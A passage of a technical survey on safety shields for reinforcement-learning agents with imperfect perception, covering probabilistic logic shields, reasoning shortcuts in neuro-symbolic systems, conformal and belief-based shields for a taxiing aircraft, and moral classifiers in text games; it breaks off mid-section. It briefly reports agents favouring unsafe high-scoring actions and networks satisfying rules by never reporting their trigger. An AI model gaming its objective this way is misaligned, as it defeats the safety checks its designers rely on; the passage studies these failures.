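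Rounding does worse when a danger falls below the cut-off. In another of the paper's examples, the detectors report a 0.6 chance of fire above the agent, 0.4 on its right, and 0.1 below and on its left. Rounding turns the 0.4 into "no fire", so the shield does not restrict going right. The weighted shield makes going right less likely, but only slightly if the original policy strongly favours it. If that policy goes right with probability 0.8 and divides the rest equally among staying put and the other three directions, the agent goes right 84 per cent of the time with rounding and 75 per cent with weighting.

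Reweighting alone does little to make a reckless policy safer, so Yang and colleagues also train the policy through the shield. The learner improves the shielded probabilities $\pi^{+}$ directly and receives a penalty of $-\alpha \log P_{\pi^{+}}(\text{safe}|s)$. The penalty is zero when the next step is certain to be safe and grows as the chance of safety falls. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

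### Does rounding cause the violations?

Yang and colleagues tested the method in three games. In Stars, the agent collects stars on a 15-by-15 grid and must avoid stationary fires. In their version of Pacman, the fires are moving ghosts. In Car Racing, the car must stay off the grass, although driving on it does not reduce its reward. Each game had an easier and a harder version. They trained every agent five times with different random seeds, for 600,000 steps each time.

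They trained neural networks as the noisy detectors, using 2,000 or 3,000 randomly generated images, until accuracy exceeded 99 per cent on 100 other images. They argue that even with detectors this accurate, rounding the readings is "harmful for safety". With noisy detectors, their agent committed 24.5 per cent fewer violations than an agent whose shield rounded the readings and rejected unsafe actions.

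With perfect detectors, however, the difference was 25.7 per cent. A perfect reading is already 0 or 1, so rounding leaves it unchanged and cannot explain this difference. The scores for each game, which count violations from the start of training on a separate scale from 0 to 1, show the same pattern:

| Game | Rounding shield, perfect detectors | Rounding shield, noisy detectors | Weighted shield, perfect detectors | Weighted shield, noisy detectors | Weighted shield without penalty, noisy detectors |
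|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stars, easier | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.29 |
| Stars, harder | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.62 |
| Pacman, one ghost | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Pacman, two ghosts | 0.62 | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| Car Racing, smoother track | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Car Racing, curlier track | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Average | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.49 |

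These averages give a reduction of about 41 per cent, which is larger than the published percentages but again the same with both kinds of detector. The rounding shield did slightly worse with perfect detectors than with noisy ones, though it should have done better if rounding noisy readings were the main problem. The most likely reason is that the noisy detectors were too accurate to test how either shield copes with noise.

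Judging by the last column, most of the advantage seems to come from the penalty. Without it, the weighted shield's average was 0.49, much closer to the rounding shield's 0.55 than to the full method's 0.33. In the easier Stars game, the agent without the penalty committed many violations, where the rounding shield allowed none, and earned the highest reward of any agent. Yang and colleagues had warned that when safety is uncertain, a learner rewarded only for its score can come to favour unsafe actions that score well.

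They also explain why a shield that rejects actions can fail even with perfect information. Its learner updates the original policy as if no shield had intervened, so it learns nothing from the rejected actions. A further problem in Car Racing is that the detectors report where the grass is but not how fast the car is moving. Even correct labels therefore leave out a fact the rules need, as with Pac-Man's power pellet. The rounding shield with perfect detectors led to more violations in Car Racing (0.84 and 0.67) than no shield (0.60 and 0.55).

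The published comparison changes both the training method and the readings, so it doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. A direct test would train the same learner twice with the same penalty, once on probabilities and once on rounded readings, using detectors that make more mistakes.

### What the weighted shield does not promise

Chatterji and Acar (2024) point out in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* that the shield makes a policy safer on average but does not guarantee that any particular step is safe. The shield rules out an action only if its chance of being safe is exactly zero. Yang and colleagues prove that shielding never lowers the chance of a safe step, as calculated by the shield's own program. The gain depends on how much the actions differ in risk. If they are all equally dangerous, the shield leaves the policy unchanged and lets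 the agent act, whether each action has a 1 per cent or a 99 per cent chance of causing a crash.

Chatterji and Acar use "safe" for compliance with any norm, such as a norm of cooperation between players in a game. The delivery robot's trespass rule would fit this scheme. If the land is private with probability 0.95 and there is a 0.04 chance that someone is injured, entering complies with the rule with probability $1 - 0.95 \times 0.96 = 0.088$. A robot otherwise equally inclined to enter or pass by would then enter about 8 per cent of the time. This keeps the doubt that a cut-off would have discarded, but makes whether the robot helps a matter of chance. The probability of entering is also the same for a grazed knee as for a heart attack, because the formula includes the probability of breaking the rule but not the harm done.

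ProbLog also treats the basic facts as independent unless the programmer writes a rule that connects them. Suppose a single ghost is certainly in one of two cells, and the network gives each cell a probability of 0.5. Treated as independent, these readings leave a 25 per cent chance that both cells are empty. A move that the ghost could intercept from either cell then looks 25 per cent safe, when it is not safe at all. ProbLog allows a programmer to declare that exactly one of several facts is true, which would fix this case, but the programmer has to anticipate it. (Errors that persist from one reading to the next, like those of the gold-mining robot, are harder to write into a rule.)

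Finally, the network's probabilities have to be calibrated. A network that is right 99 per cent of the time but always reports 99.9 per cent confidence understates its error rate tenfold, so the shield's results will be wrong even though its arithmetic is correct. The detectors' test images also showed random layouts, but training can lead an agent to situations where the readings are wrong, as it did with the reversing car. The prediction sets in the next section address part of this problem by guaranteeing how often they contain the true state.

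### Looking further ahead

A move can be safe now and still lead into a trap, as happened to the vegan Pac-Man in its corridors. Yang and colleagues extended the logic program to cover more steps. In Pacman, looking two steps ahead instead of one reduced the violation score from 0.82 to 0.65, and three steps reduced it to 0.57. But the number of detectors rose from 4 to 12 and then 24, and the calculation grew exponentially. With four steps, a single evaluation took 27 seconds, far too slow for training.

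In November 2026, Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, applied the shield to whole courses of action. An "option" in reinforcement learning is a routine that runs for several steps, such as driving to the next junction on the left. The safety of an option $o$ is the chance that every step of it is safe:

$$P(\text{safe}|s,o) = E\left[\prod_{t=0}^{T_o-1} P(\text{safe}|s_t,a_t)\right],$$

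where $T_o$ is the number of steps and the average covers all the ways the option might unfold. An option with ten steps, each 98 per cent safe, is about 82 per cent safe. The shield then reweights options by the same formula that it used for single actions.

Calculating this average directly would require a model of how the environment behaves. Ascari and colleagues instead train a second network, the safety critic, on the agent's experience. After each step, they move the critic's estimate towards the product of that step's safety and the estimated safety of the rest of the option.

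They tested the method in LogiCity, a simulated town, with ten seeds and 500,000 steps per run. Half of the episodes take place during school time, and pedestrians block the shortest route to the goal. On a large map, which also has a forbidden military zone, agents with the original one-step shield committed few violations but never learned to reach the goal. Agents that shielded options learned to reach it. They committed almost no violations with a critic trained in advance, and with a critic that was still learning they committed 83 per cent fewer than the safer of the two other methods that solved the task. On a smaller map, the car sometimes repeats its last move involuntarily, as if it had momentum. Agents with either kind of shield solved the task, but option shielding reduced violations by 98 per cent with a trained critic and by 75 per cent with one that was still learning.

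These improvements are large, but they were obtained with correct rules and perfect detectors. Multiplying the probability of safety over many steps would compound detector errors. If a detector reported a 2 per cent chance of a pedestrian in every empty cell, an empty route of 5 cells would look 90 per cent safe and one of 20 cells only 67 per cent. The shield would then push the agent away from long detours, which are sometimes the only safe routes.

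### When the symbols mean something else

Yang and colleagues trained their detectors on images in which they knew where the fires were. Labelling every relevant fact in thousands of real images is expensive. Since a program like ProbLog passes corrections back to the networks, a designer can skip these labels and train the networks only on the outcome of the rule, such as whether a human driver stopped. The networks must then learn what "red light" and "pedestrian" refer to from that outcome alone.

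They can get this wrong and still predict every outcome correctly. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, analyse this problem, known as a reasoning shortcut. Take the rule that a car must stop if there is a red light or a pedestrian, and must otherwise go:

| In the image | Correct symbols | Swapped symbols | Outcome with either |
|---|---|---|---|
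| neither | none | none | go |
| red light | red | person | stop |
| pedestrian | person | red | stop |
| both | red, person | red, person | stop |

The training data contain only the images and the outcomes, so nothing distinguishes the two columns of symbols. More data would not help, because the table already covers every case. The swap is only one possible assignment. A network can assign any of the three combinations of symbols that mean "stop" to each of the three situations that require stopping, which gives $3^3 = 27$ assignments. All 27 predict every outcome correctly, but 26 of them assign the wrong symbols to at least one situation.

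The error has no effect until somebody changes the rule. Marconato and colleagues imagine reusing the network in an autonomous ambulance, which may ignore red lights in an emergency if no pedestrians are on the road. With the swapped symbols, the ambulance waits at a red light at an empty junction because the network reports a pedestrian. If the light is green and a pedestrian steps out, the network reports only a red light, and the ambulance drives on. A supervisor's designers would expect to be able to add an exception like this without retraining the detectors, but here doing so causes the accident.

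The problem can occur without ProbLog. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) had already argued that it affects any system trained on a measure that ignores the quality of the symbols. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces it to symmetries in the rules, such as "red" and "person" being interchangeable in the rule for stopping. In one of its examples, rules about sums leave eight ways to match four symbols to four digits.

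Another shortcut is to avoid triggering the rule. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) explains that a rule of the form "if $P$ then $Q$" holds whenever $P$ is false, so a network can satisfy it by never reporting $P$. The risk is greatest when the rules provide most of the training signal. A network trained only to minimise trespass violations could learn to report that no land is private. The same could happen with a probabilistic shield if the safety penalty also trained the detectors, since reporting no fires reduces the penalty as effectively as avoiding them. It could not happen in Yang and colleagues' system because they kept their detectors fixed while the agent learned.

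### Remedies and how well they work

The most direct remedy is to label some of the symbols. One image labelled "red light, no pedestrian" rules out the swap in the table, though not every other wrong assignment. Designers can also add a rule that breaks the symmetry, such as that a light is never red and green at once. A network that reports "red" for a pedestrian will then break the rule when a pedestrian appears beside a green light, provided that it recognises green lights correctly.

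Another option is to restrict each network's input. If the network for "red" receives only the part of the image with the traffic light, and the network for "person" receives only the road, all 26 wrong assignments become impossible. Marconato and colleagues tested this approach, called disentanglement, on two artificial tasks whose training data covered every combination. In one task, adding two handwritten digits, the networks had to learn the digits from the sums. Depending on the system, 83 to 100 per cent of well-trained networks learned a shortcut without disentanglement, while none did with it.

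Disentanglement was not enough when the data were incomplete. In a harder version of the addition task, the training set contained only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with both digits even or both odd. The networks predicted the sums well, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.99, but their digit scores were close to zero. No single remedy solved this. Combining digit labels with two further penalties raised the digit scores to 0.96 and 0.99 in two of the three systems, but only to 0.47 in the third.

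A second task that uses the same symbols can also help. When networks had to predict both the sum and the product of two digits, all three systems learned the digits almost perfectly. The difficulty is finding a suitable second task. For the car, the ambulance rule would be a good candidate because it treats red lights and pedestrians differently, but training on it would require examples of ambulances in emergencies.

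Marconato and colleagues also used real driving scenes from a dataset called BDD-OIA, with 21 symbols and four possible actions. The entropy penalty in the table below discourages a network from using only a few of its symbols:

| Training | F1 for actions | F1 for symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Outcomes only | 0.71 | 0.39 |
| Outcomes and entropy penalty | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Outcomes and symbol labels | 0.68 | 0.61 |
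| Outcomes, symbol labels and entropy penalty | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Labelling the symbols made them much more reliable but slightly reduced the accuracy of the actions. A designer who judged the systems only by their actions would therefore pick one with worse symbols. The symbols for turning left remained poor even with labels, because many of their human annotations were wrong.

Later work has not found a general solution. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, a survey by Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2025), lists ten remedies. Four of them, including symbol labels, had been tried on BDD-OIA, and none removed all the shortcuts there. Symbol labels and prototypes did work on arithmetic and simple logic puzzles. The prototype method needs less labelling, since it uses only a few labelled examples of each symbol as reference points.

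The survey also describes ways to detect the problem. Before anyone trains a network, a program called countrss can estimate how many shortcuts a set of rules allows. Designers can also train several networks on the same outcomes and compare their symbols. If one network reports a pedestrian where another reports a red light, the rules don't determine what the symbols mean. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the networks may have learned the same shortcut.

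## An aircraft on a taxiway: permitting only what is safe in every state that may be true

The weighted shield in the fire games uses its network's probabilities without checking them, so an overconfident network can make a dangerous move look safe. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) instead rely on measured errors in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*. Their system uses a camera to steer an aircraft along the centre line of a taxiway. For each image, a neural network returns a prediction set, a list of positions built to contain the true one with a chosen probability. The shield permits an action only if it would permit that action in every position on the list.

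The aircraft can be in 15 positions, each combining one of five offsets from the centre line with one of three headings. It moves forward at every step, and the controller can go straight, turn left or turn right. A run fails if the aircraft leaves the taxiway or rotates too far. The experiments used a simulator, with a small wheeled robot in place of the aircraft. Scarbro and colleagues placed the robot at random on the taxiway, recorded 5,500 camera images with the true positions, and kept 825 of them (15 per cent) for calibration.

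### Calibrating the set

The technique behind these sets is conformal prediction. It needs a trained classifier and some examples with known answers from outside the training data. The designer gives each of these examples a score, such as one minus the probability that the network assigned to the true position, so that a high score marks a bad mistake. With $N$ scores and a tolerated error rate $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score with rank

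$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil,$$

counting from the smallest and rounding up. With 999 examples and $\alpha = 0.05$, $k$ is 1,000 × 0.95 = 950, so the cut-off is the 950th smallest score. For a new image, the prediction set contains every position whose score would not exceed the cut-off.

The method works because a new image drawn in the same way as the other 999 is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking. In 950 of those places, the score of its true position falls within the cut-off, so the set contains the true position with at least 95 per cent probability. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives an upper limit of $1 - \alpha + 1/(N+1)$, here 95.1 per cent. This holds however bad the network is, but a poor network produces large sets, which *Theoretical Foundations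 of Conformal Prediction* (2024) treats as a sign of high uncertainty.

High coverage requires many examples. With 825 calibration images, the cut-off for 99.5 per cent coverage is the 822nd score, so it depends on the few worst images. With fewer than 199 images, the formula gives a rank higher than $N$, and every set must contain all the positions.

### Intersecting the permitted actions

Scarbro and colleagues begin with a shield for an aircraft that always knows its position. For each position $s$ and action $a$, a program calculates $\sigma(s,a)$, the lowest chance of failure within a fixed number of steps that any policy could achieve after taking $a$. The shield $\Delta(s)$ permits the actions for which $\sigma(s,a)$ is no higher than a limit $\lambda$. For a prediction set $C$, the conformal shield takes the intersection:

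$$\hat{\Delta}(C) = \bigcap_{s \in C} \Delta(s).$$

Their published model of the taxiway shows how this works. Suppose the aircraft is certainly at the far left, but its heading is in doubt. The model gives each command a 10 per cent chance of misfiring, which this example ignores:

| Heading | Go straight | Turn left | Turn right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight ahead | permitted | leaves the taxiway | permitted |
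| To the left | leaves the taxiway | rotates too far | permitted |
| To the right | permitted | permitted | rotates too far |

Suppose the cut-off is 0.95, so that the set includes every heading with a probability of at least 0.05. For one image, the network gives 0.60 to "left", 0.38 to "straight ahead" and 0.02 to "right". The set contains "left" and "straight ahead", and turning right is the only action permitted in both rows. For another image, the network gives 0.70 to "right", 0.24 to "straight ahead" and 0.06 to "left". The set contains all three headings, and each action is forbidden in at least one row, so the intersection is empty and the aircraft is in a stuck state.

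Going straight would have been safe with probability 0.94, but the intersection rule ignores how likely each heading is. Uncertainty about the heading matters less closer to the centre line. If the aircraft is only slightly to the left, it can safely go straight for one step whatever its heading.

Many earlier shields avoid stuck states by comparing each action with the safest one available in the same position, so at least one action always passes. Scarbro and colleagues object that even the safest action may be entirely unsafe. Their fixed limit $\lambda$ rules out such actions, but it can leave the aircraft with no permitted action.

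### What the guarantee covers

The 95 per cent is an average over all positions. Coverage could be 100 per cent for the nine images in ten taken near the centre line and 50 per cent for those taken at the edge, where mistakes are most dangerous. A better calibration method cannot fix this in general. According to *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024), guaranteeing coverage for each individual case without assumptions about the data requires including every possible answer.

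The average also depends on where the aircraft goes. If an agent with the error rates just described spent 40 per cent of its time at the edge instead of 10, coverage would fall from 95 to 80 per cent, even with the same camera and network. Scarbro and colleagues calibrated on images taken at random positions, but the shield and the controller determine which positions the aircraft visits. The researchers propose running the shielded agent, collecting new calibration images along its route and repeating the process, but they have not tested this.

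Even without such a shift, the guarantee applies to one image at a time, and *Batch Predictive Inference* (2024) explains that extending it usefully to several is not simple. If misses were independent, a system with 95 per cent coverage would miss at least once in 20 steps with probability $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64 per cent. Successive camera images look alike, so real misses probably cluster. More runs would then have no miss, but a run with one would probably have several in a row. A miss need not cause an accident, since the chosen action may also be safe in the true position.

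Scarbro and colleagues do prove a bound for whole journeys, but only for an agent that perceives its position perfectly, starts in a safe position and never reaches a stuck state. The chance that it fails within $n$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1-\lambda)^{n}.$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$ and $n = 100$, the bound is 63 per cent. The strictest limit in their experiments was $\lambda = 0.1$, which gives 96 per cent after 30 steps. A sharper proof could not lower these figures in general, because a simple system described in the paper reaches the bound exactly. They also construct a system in which the shield's permitted actions lead to a stuck state with a probability as close to 1 as desired. They leave a proof of safety for the conformal shield itself to future work.

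### Failing, getting stuck or finishing

In the taxiway experiments, raising the coverage from 95 to 99 and then 99.5 per cent reduced failures but made the conformal shield get stuck more often. Scarbro and colleagues compared it with a shield that uses only the network's top prediction and never gets stuck. At 95 per cent coverage, the conformal shield rarely got stuck and completed more runs than this baseline, but at the higher levels it got stuck so often that it completed fewer.

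Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, later put figures on this trade-off. They used the same simulated camera data with a controller trained by reinforcement learning, and ran 200 trials of 20 steps at each setting:

| Coverage | Failed | Stuck | Finished safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| 99.5% | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |

At 99.5 per cent coverage, only 29 of the 200 runs avoided getting stuck, and 25 of those failed. The shield therefore reduced failures mainly by ending runs early, not by steering the aircraft better.

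The 75 per cent failure rate is higher than the guarantee suggests. In this model, an action that is permitted in the true position never causes a failure at the next step, so a run should fail only after at least one miss. With independent misses at 5 per cent of steps, at most 64 per cent of runs could have failed, so the sets seem to have missed at more than 5 per cent of steps. One likely reason is that the shield combines a set of offsets with a set of headings. If each misses 5 per cent of the time, the pair can miss up to 10 per cent of the time.

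### Keeping every possibility

Misses would disappear if the set contained every state that could be true. Carr, Junges and colleagues (2022) built a shield on this principle in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability*. The shield tracks the belief support, the set of all states with a probability above zero given everything the agent has done and observed. Updating this set requires knowing which transitions and observations are possible, but not how probable they are.

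The shield permits an action only if every support that could follow is "winning", meaning that some policy starting there avoids all the bad states with certainty and reaches the goal with probability one. Carr and colleagues require the goal to remain reachable because a shield that only avoids bad states may eventually block every action. They rely on a proof that if one belief is winning, so is every other belief with the same support, whatever probabilities it assigns to those states.

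They tested the shield on six grid-world tasks, including a maze with hidden traps and a chase by a faster robot. Over 5,000 episodes, an agent without a shield committed an average of 3,153 violations during learning and 1,023 afterwards. The shielded agent committed none in either phase. When they phased the shield out gradually, the agent committed 27 violations during learning and 5 afterwards, so it had learned to avoid most violations without the shield.

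The guarantee requires a model that includes every transition that can happen, and the shield can be far too cautious. It treats a state with a probability of one in ten thousand the same as one with a probability of a half. In the chase, it blocked moves that would very rarely have led to a collision. On Scarbro and Mangal's taxiing task, it found no winning support. The network's readings overlapped so much that positions requiring opposite corrections always remained possible together, as in the example at the far left of the taxiway. The shield blocked almost every run from the first step.

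The shield also takes a lot of computation. A system with $n$ states has $2^n - 1$ possible supports, which is 65,535 for 16 states and more than $10^{100}$ for 344. Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025), in *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, measured the time for mazes of increasing size. Computing a shield took 18 seconds with 65 states, 10 minutes with 101 and an hour and three-quarters with 257, and did not finish within the time limit with 401. They then divided the mazes into overlapping parts, computed a shield for each, and permitted only the actions that all the relevant shields permitted. This method solved the largest maze in 27 minutes. It makes larger problems feasible but does not make the shield less cautious.

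### Intervals around the error rates

Scarbro and Mangal look for a middle course that uses the probabilities without relying on them too much. They start from the probability that the network reports position $o$ when the aircraft is in position $s$, which the agent's route does not affect. An agent that spends more time at the edge receives more images from there, but each image is as hard to read as before.

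A designer can estimate these error rates only from a limited number of labelled images, so Scarbro and Mangal replace each rate with a confidence interval. They use Clopper–Pearson intervals, which are standard and valid for any sample size. If the network never confuses two positions in 50 test images, the 95 per cent interval for that error still extends from 0 to 7.1 per cent. With 500 images, it extends only to 0.7 per cent. The taxiing task has 16 states (the 15 positions and a failure state) and 16 possible readings, which makes 256 intervals. To be 95 per cent confident that all of them are correct, a designer has to widen each one, and the upper limit after 50 images rises from 7.1 to about 17 per cent.

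Bayes' rule turns a single set of error rates into a single belief. With intervals, every admissible choice of rates produces a different belief, so the shield has to track a set of beliefs. In an example from the paper, a system is in state 1 or state 2, and the probability of state 1 is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6. The next reading occurs with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest and highest probabilities of state 1 after that reading are

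$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.7}{0.4 \times 0.7 + 0.6 \times 0.4} \approx 0.54 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.2} \approx 0.87.$$

The shield permits an action only if, under every belief in the set, the action is safe with probability at least $\beta$. An action that is safe only in state 1 passes if $\beta$ is 0.5 and fails if $\beta$ is 0.6. A shield that used the midpoint of each range would put the probability of state 1 at 0.73 and permit the action in both cases.

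The exact set of beliefs soon becomes too complicated to store, because the number of its corners can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Scarbro and Mangal therefore enclose it in a simpler shape, the "envelope", that records a lower and an upper limit for the probability of each state. They find these limits by linear programming, a standard optimisation method. The envelope may include beliefs that could never arise. These extra beliefs can make the shield block an acceptable action, but they cannot make it permit one that fails the test.

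The guarantee depends on the intervals containing the true error rates, which they do with a chosen level of confidence. If so, the system stays safe for $H$ steps with a probability of at least $(\beta\gamma)^H$, where $\gamma$ is the lowest chance that an action permitted in the true state keeps the system safe for one step. In all four test tasks $\gamma$ is 1, so with $\beta = 0.95$ the guaranteed chance of staying safe for 20 steps is only 36 per cent. The shield did better in practice, where 66 per cent of the taxiing runs at that setting avoided failure. Unlike the guarantee from conformal prediction, this one still holds if the route changes. It would no longer hold if dirt on the lens pushed the true error rates outside the intervals.

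### Results on four tasks

Scarbro and Mangal compared five shields. One uses only the latest reading, and another keeps a single belief based on the estimated error rates. The other three are the envelope, a version of it that takes less computation because it samples 500 beliefs instead of enclosing them all, and the support-based shield of Carr and colleagues. All five worked with a controller trained by reinforcement learning. If the shield rejected the controller's proposed action, it substituted a random permitted one.

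The taxiing task uses error data from a real taxiing network. The obstacle task is a grid with 50 states but only three different observations. CartPole, which requires balancing a pole on a moving cart, has 82 states and 82 observations. In the refuelling task, a vehicle must cross a grid without colliding or running out of fuel. The two most important facts in this task are whether the vehicle has crashed and whether any fuel is left, and Scarbro and Mangal hid both from the agent.

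The table gives the percentages of runs that failed, got stuck and finished safely, in that order. Each shield has the threshold that gave it the fewest failures, and each run used error rates drawn at random from within the intervals:

| Shield | Taxiing | Obstacles | CartPole | Refuelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest reading | 8.5 / 91.5 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 97.5 / 2.5 |
| Single belief | 35.5 / 15.5 / 49 | 16 / 52.5 / 31.5 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | 0 / 84 / 16 |
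| Sampled beliefs | 26.5 / 26.5 / 47 | 8.5 / 86 / 5.5 | 0.5 / 0 / 99.5 | 0 / 100 / 0 |
| Envelope | 25.5 / 21.5 / 53 | 5.5 / 80.5 / 14 | not feasible | not feasible |
| Support-based | 9 / 91 / 0 | 1 / 99 / 0 | 1.5 / 0 / 98.5 | not feasible |

The choice of shield hardly matters in CartPole, because each reading almost identifies the state. In the taxiing and obstacle tasks, where readings are ambiguous, a shield that ignores either history or probabilities blocks nearly everything. The envelope allows some runs to finish and has fewer failures than the single belief. When Scarbro and Mangal searched the intervals for the error rates that would cause the most failures, the envelope still did better in taxiing, with 27 per cent failures against 37.5 per cent for the single belief.

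The envelope is slow to compute, averaging 83 milliseconds per decision on the taxiing task, compared with 21 for the sampled version and about 0.01 for the single belief. At 83 milliseconds, it is fast enough for many slow vehicles, but computing it was impractical for CartPole, which has 82 states, and the refuelling task, which has 344. The sampled version ran on all four tasks, but it lacks the guarantee because it can miss the worst belief.

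In the comparison with the conformal shield, which used the simulated camera data, the envelope failed in 32 per cent of runs, got stuck in 46 per cent and finished 22 per cent. The conformal shield at 99.5 per cent coverage failed far less often but finished only 2 per cent of runs. The single belief finished the most runs, 38 per cent, but failed in 47 per cent.

### The price of caution

These results make it possible to estimate what a conservative default costs. The table compares a permissive setting with a cautious one for the same task and counts the additional stuck runs for each failure avoided:

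| Task | Permissive setting | Cautious setting | Failures avoided per 100 runs | Extra stuck runs per 100 | Stuck runs per failure avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing, simulated camera | conformal, 95% | conformal, 99.5% | 62.5 | 85.5 | 1.4 |
| Taxiing, real error data | single belief, β = 0.90 | envelope, β = 0.90 | 10.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| Obstacles | single belief, β = 0.90 | envelope, β = 0.95 | 24.5 | 52.5 | 2.1 |
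| Refuelling | latest reading, β = 0.50 | single belief, β = 0.90 | 3 | 84 | 28 |

These ratios are rough because each setting had only 200 runs, but they differ greatly between tasks. In the taxiing and obstacle tasks, caution is worthwhile if a failure is more than about twice as bad as getting stuck. In the refuelling task, the permissive shield finished 97 per cent of its runs, and preventing failures in the other 3 per cent is worthwhile only if a failure is at least 28 times as bad as getting stuck.

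Extra caution can also add almost no safety. In the taxiing task with real error data, raising the threshold of the single-belief shield from 0.90 to 0.95, the strictest setting, lowered failures from 36 to 35.5 per cent, a difference well within chance, but raised stuck runs from 1 to 15.5 per cent.

### When nothing is permitted

All these ratios depend on how bad it is to get stuck, which the experiments do not measure. A run ends when the shield permits no action, so the simulation does not show what happens to the aircraft next. In the taxiway model, the aircraft rolls forward at every step and cannot stop. Scarbro and colleagues say possible responses include taking another camera reading, going straight, halting and alerting a human operator, but they treat the choice as outside the scope of their work.

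Another reading helps if it is likely to resolve the doubt. In the chase task, the agent could scan the whole grid instead of moving. When Carr and colleagues' shield blocked two directions, the agent scanned to narrow down where its pursuer might be. A taxiing aircraft keeps moving while it waits for the next image, and if glare caused the doubt, the next image will probably have glare too.

The agent could also take the least dangerous action. The Pac-Man supervisor does something similar when it ranks forbidden moves by how much of the rule set they violate. The conformal shield already calculates $\sigma(s,a)$ for every position and action, so it could choose the action whose highest risk across the prediction set is lowest. In the example at the far left of the taxiway, however, every action leads to failure under at least one heading, so this rule cannot separate them. The network's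 probabilities can still be used to rank the actions, because going straight is safe with probability 0.94, turning left with 0.70 and turning right with 0.30. An agent that goes straight on these figures is again relying on probabilities that may be badly calibrated, but it has no better information at this point.

Handing control to a person works only if that person is ready and has time to understand the situation. Scarbro and colleagues suggest using stuck states as an early warning that autonomous control has become risky, and measuring before deployment how often they occur. If a shield got stuck in 85 per cent of short runs, an airport would know that it needed a better camera or a driver in the cockpit.

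Halting by default only delays an aircraft on an empty taxiway, but on an active runway it may leave the aircraft in the path of another one landing. The shield therefore has to check stopping, like any other action, in every position that may be true. If the prediction set includes both "on the runway" and "short of the runway", the first may rule out stopping and the second may rule out going on, so the intersection of permitted actions is again empty. A default of restraint worked for Arkin's ethical governor because a robot can nearly always hold its fire. It does not suit every predicate, as the duty to help the injured showed, and on the road a stopping manoeuvre has itself caused serious harm.

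A designer can reduce the problem by making the shield intervene earlier. Carr and colleagues permit an action only if a safe way to the goal will still exist afterwards, whichever possible state turns out to be true. At the airport, this rule would keep the aircraft off the runway until the shield could establish that it would get across, so it would wait only where waiting is harmless. But requiring certainty left the support-based shield with no workable region on the taxiway. A threshold like $\beta$ could relax the requirement, for example to a 99 per cent chance that the aircraft can either stop safely or clear the runway at every later step. The shield would then need a reliable label for "runway" as well as for the aircraft's position, and a missing label would again make stopping look safe.

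## Text games with labels for harm and trespass: learned moral classifiers

Text adventure games have become a common test of labelling functions for moral words such as "theft" and "trespass". Researchers cannot measure whether an action is theft or trespass in the way they can measure an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway. In these games, the player reads a description of a scene, types a command such as "go west", and reads what happens next. A learning agent's observations and actions are therefore both sentences, and a classifier has to predict from them whether an action does harm.

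### Labels for every harmful act in 25 games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) introduced the first large test of this kind, Jiminy Cricket, built from 25 games by Infocom, a leading publisher of text adventures in the 1980s. Students learned the games' programming language and spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of source code, marking the places where something morally significant happens. Each of their 3,712 annotations records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is, from 1 to 3. Killing a person is a 3, theft a 2 and trespassing a 1. A failed attempt is rated one level lower, but never below 1.

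The label depends on what happens in the game as well as on what the player types. In *The Lurking Horror*, for example, the annotators assigned a severity of 2 to the code that runs when the player smashes a window with a weapon and does permanent damage.

Hendrycks and colleagues intended the labels only for scoring agents, because nobody could provide such dense feedback in most real settings. To avoid harm, an agent therefore needs its own labelling function.

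### A cut-off on a moral score

For this function they used RoBERTa, a language model from 2019, which they trained further on short scenarios about everyday morality. It receives the command as a sentence, such as "I get glasses.", and returns a score $f_{\text{immoral}}$. The agent subtracts a penalty from the command's value if the score passes a cut-off $\tau$:

$$Q'(c_t,a_t) = Q(c_t,a_t) - \gamma\,\mathbb{1}\left[f_{\text{immoral}}(a_t) > \tau\right].$$

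Here $c_t$ is the recent text of the game, $Q$ is the agent's ordinary estimate of future reward, and the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. $\gamma$ is the size of the penalty, not a discount factor. Setting it to 10 effectively bans the command.

The researchers set $\tau$ at 0.39, where the classifier wrongly flagged 10 per cent of the harmless commands in a test along expert routes through the games. In the same test, the classifier scored a randomly chosen harmful command higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 72.5 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

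They compared this agent with one that used the true annotations, which it obtained by trying out each candidate command in the game before choosing. They also tested the labels as penalties of 0.5 on the reward during training. "Harm" in the table is the total severity of harm to others per episode:

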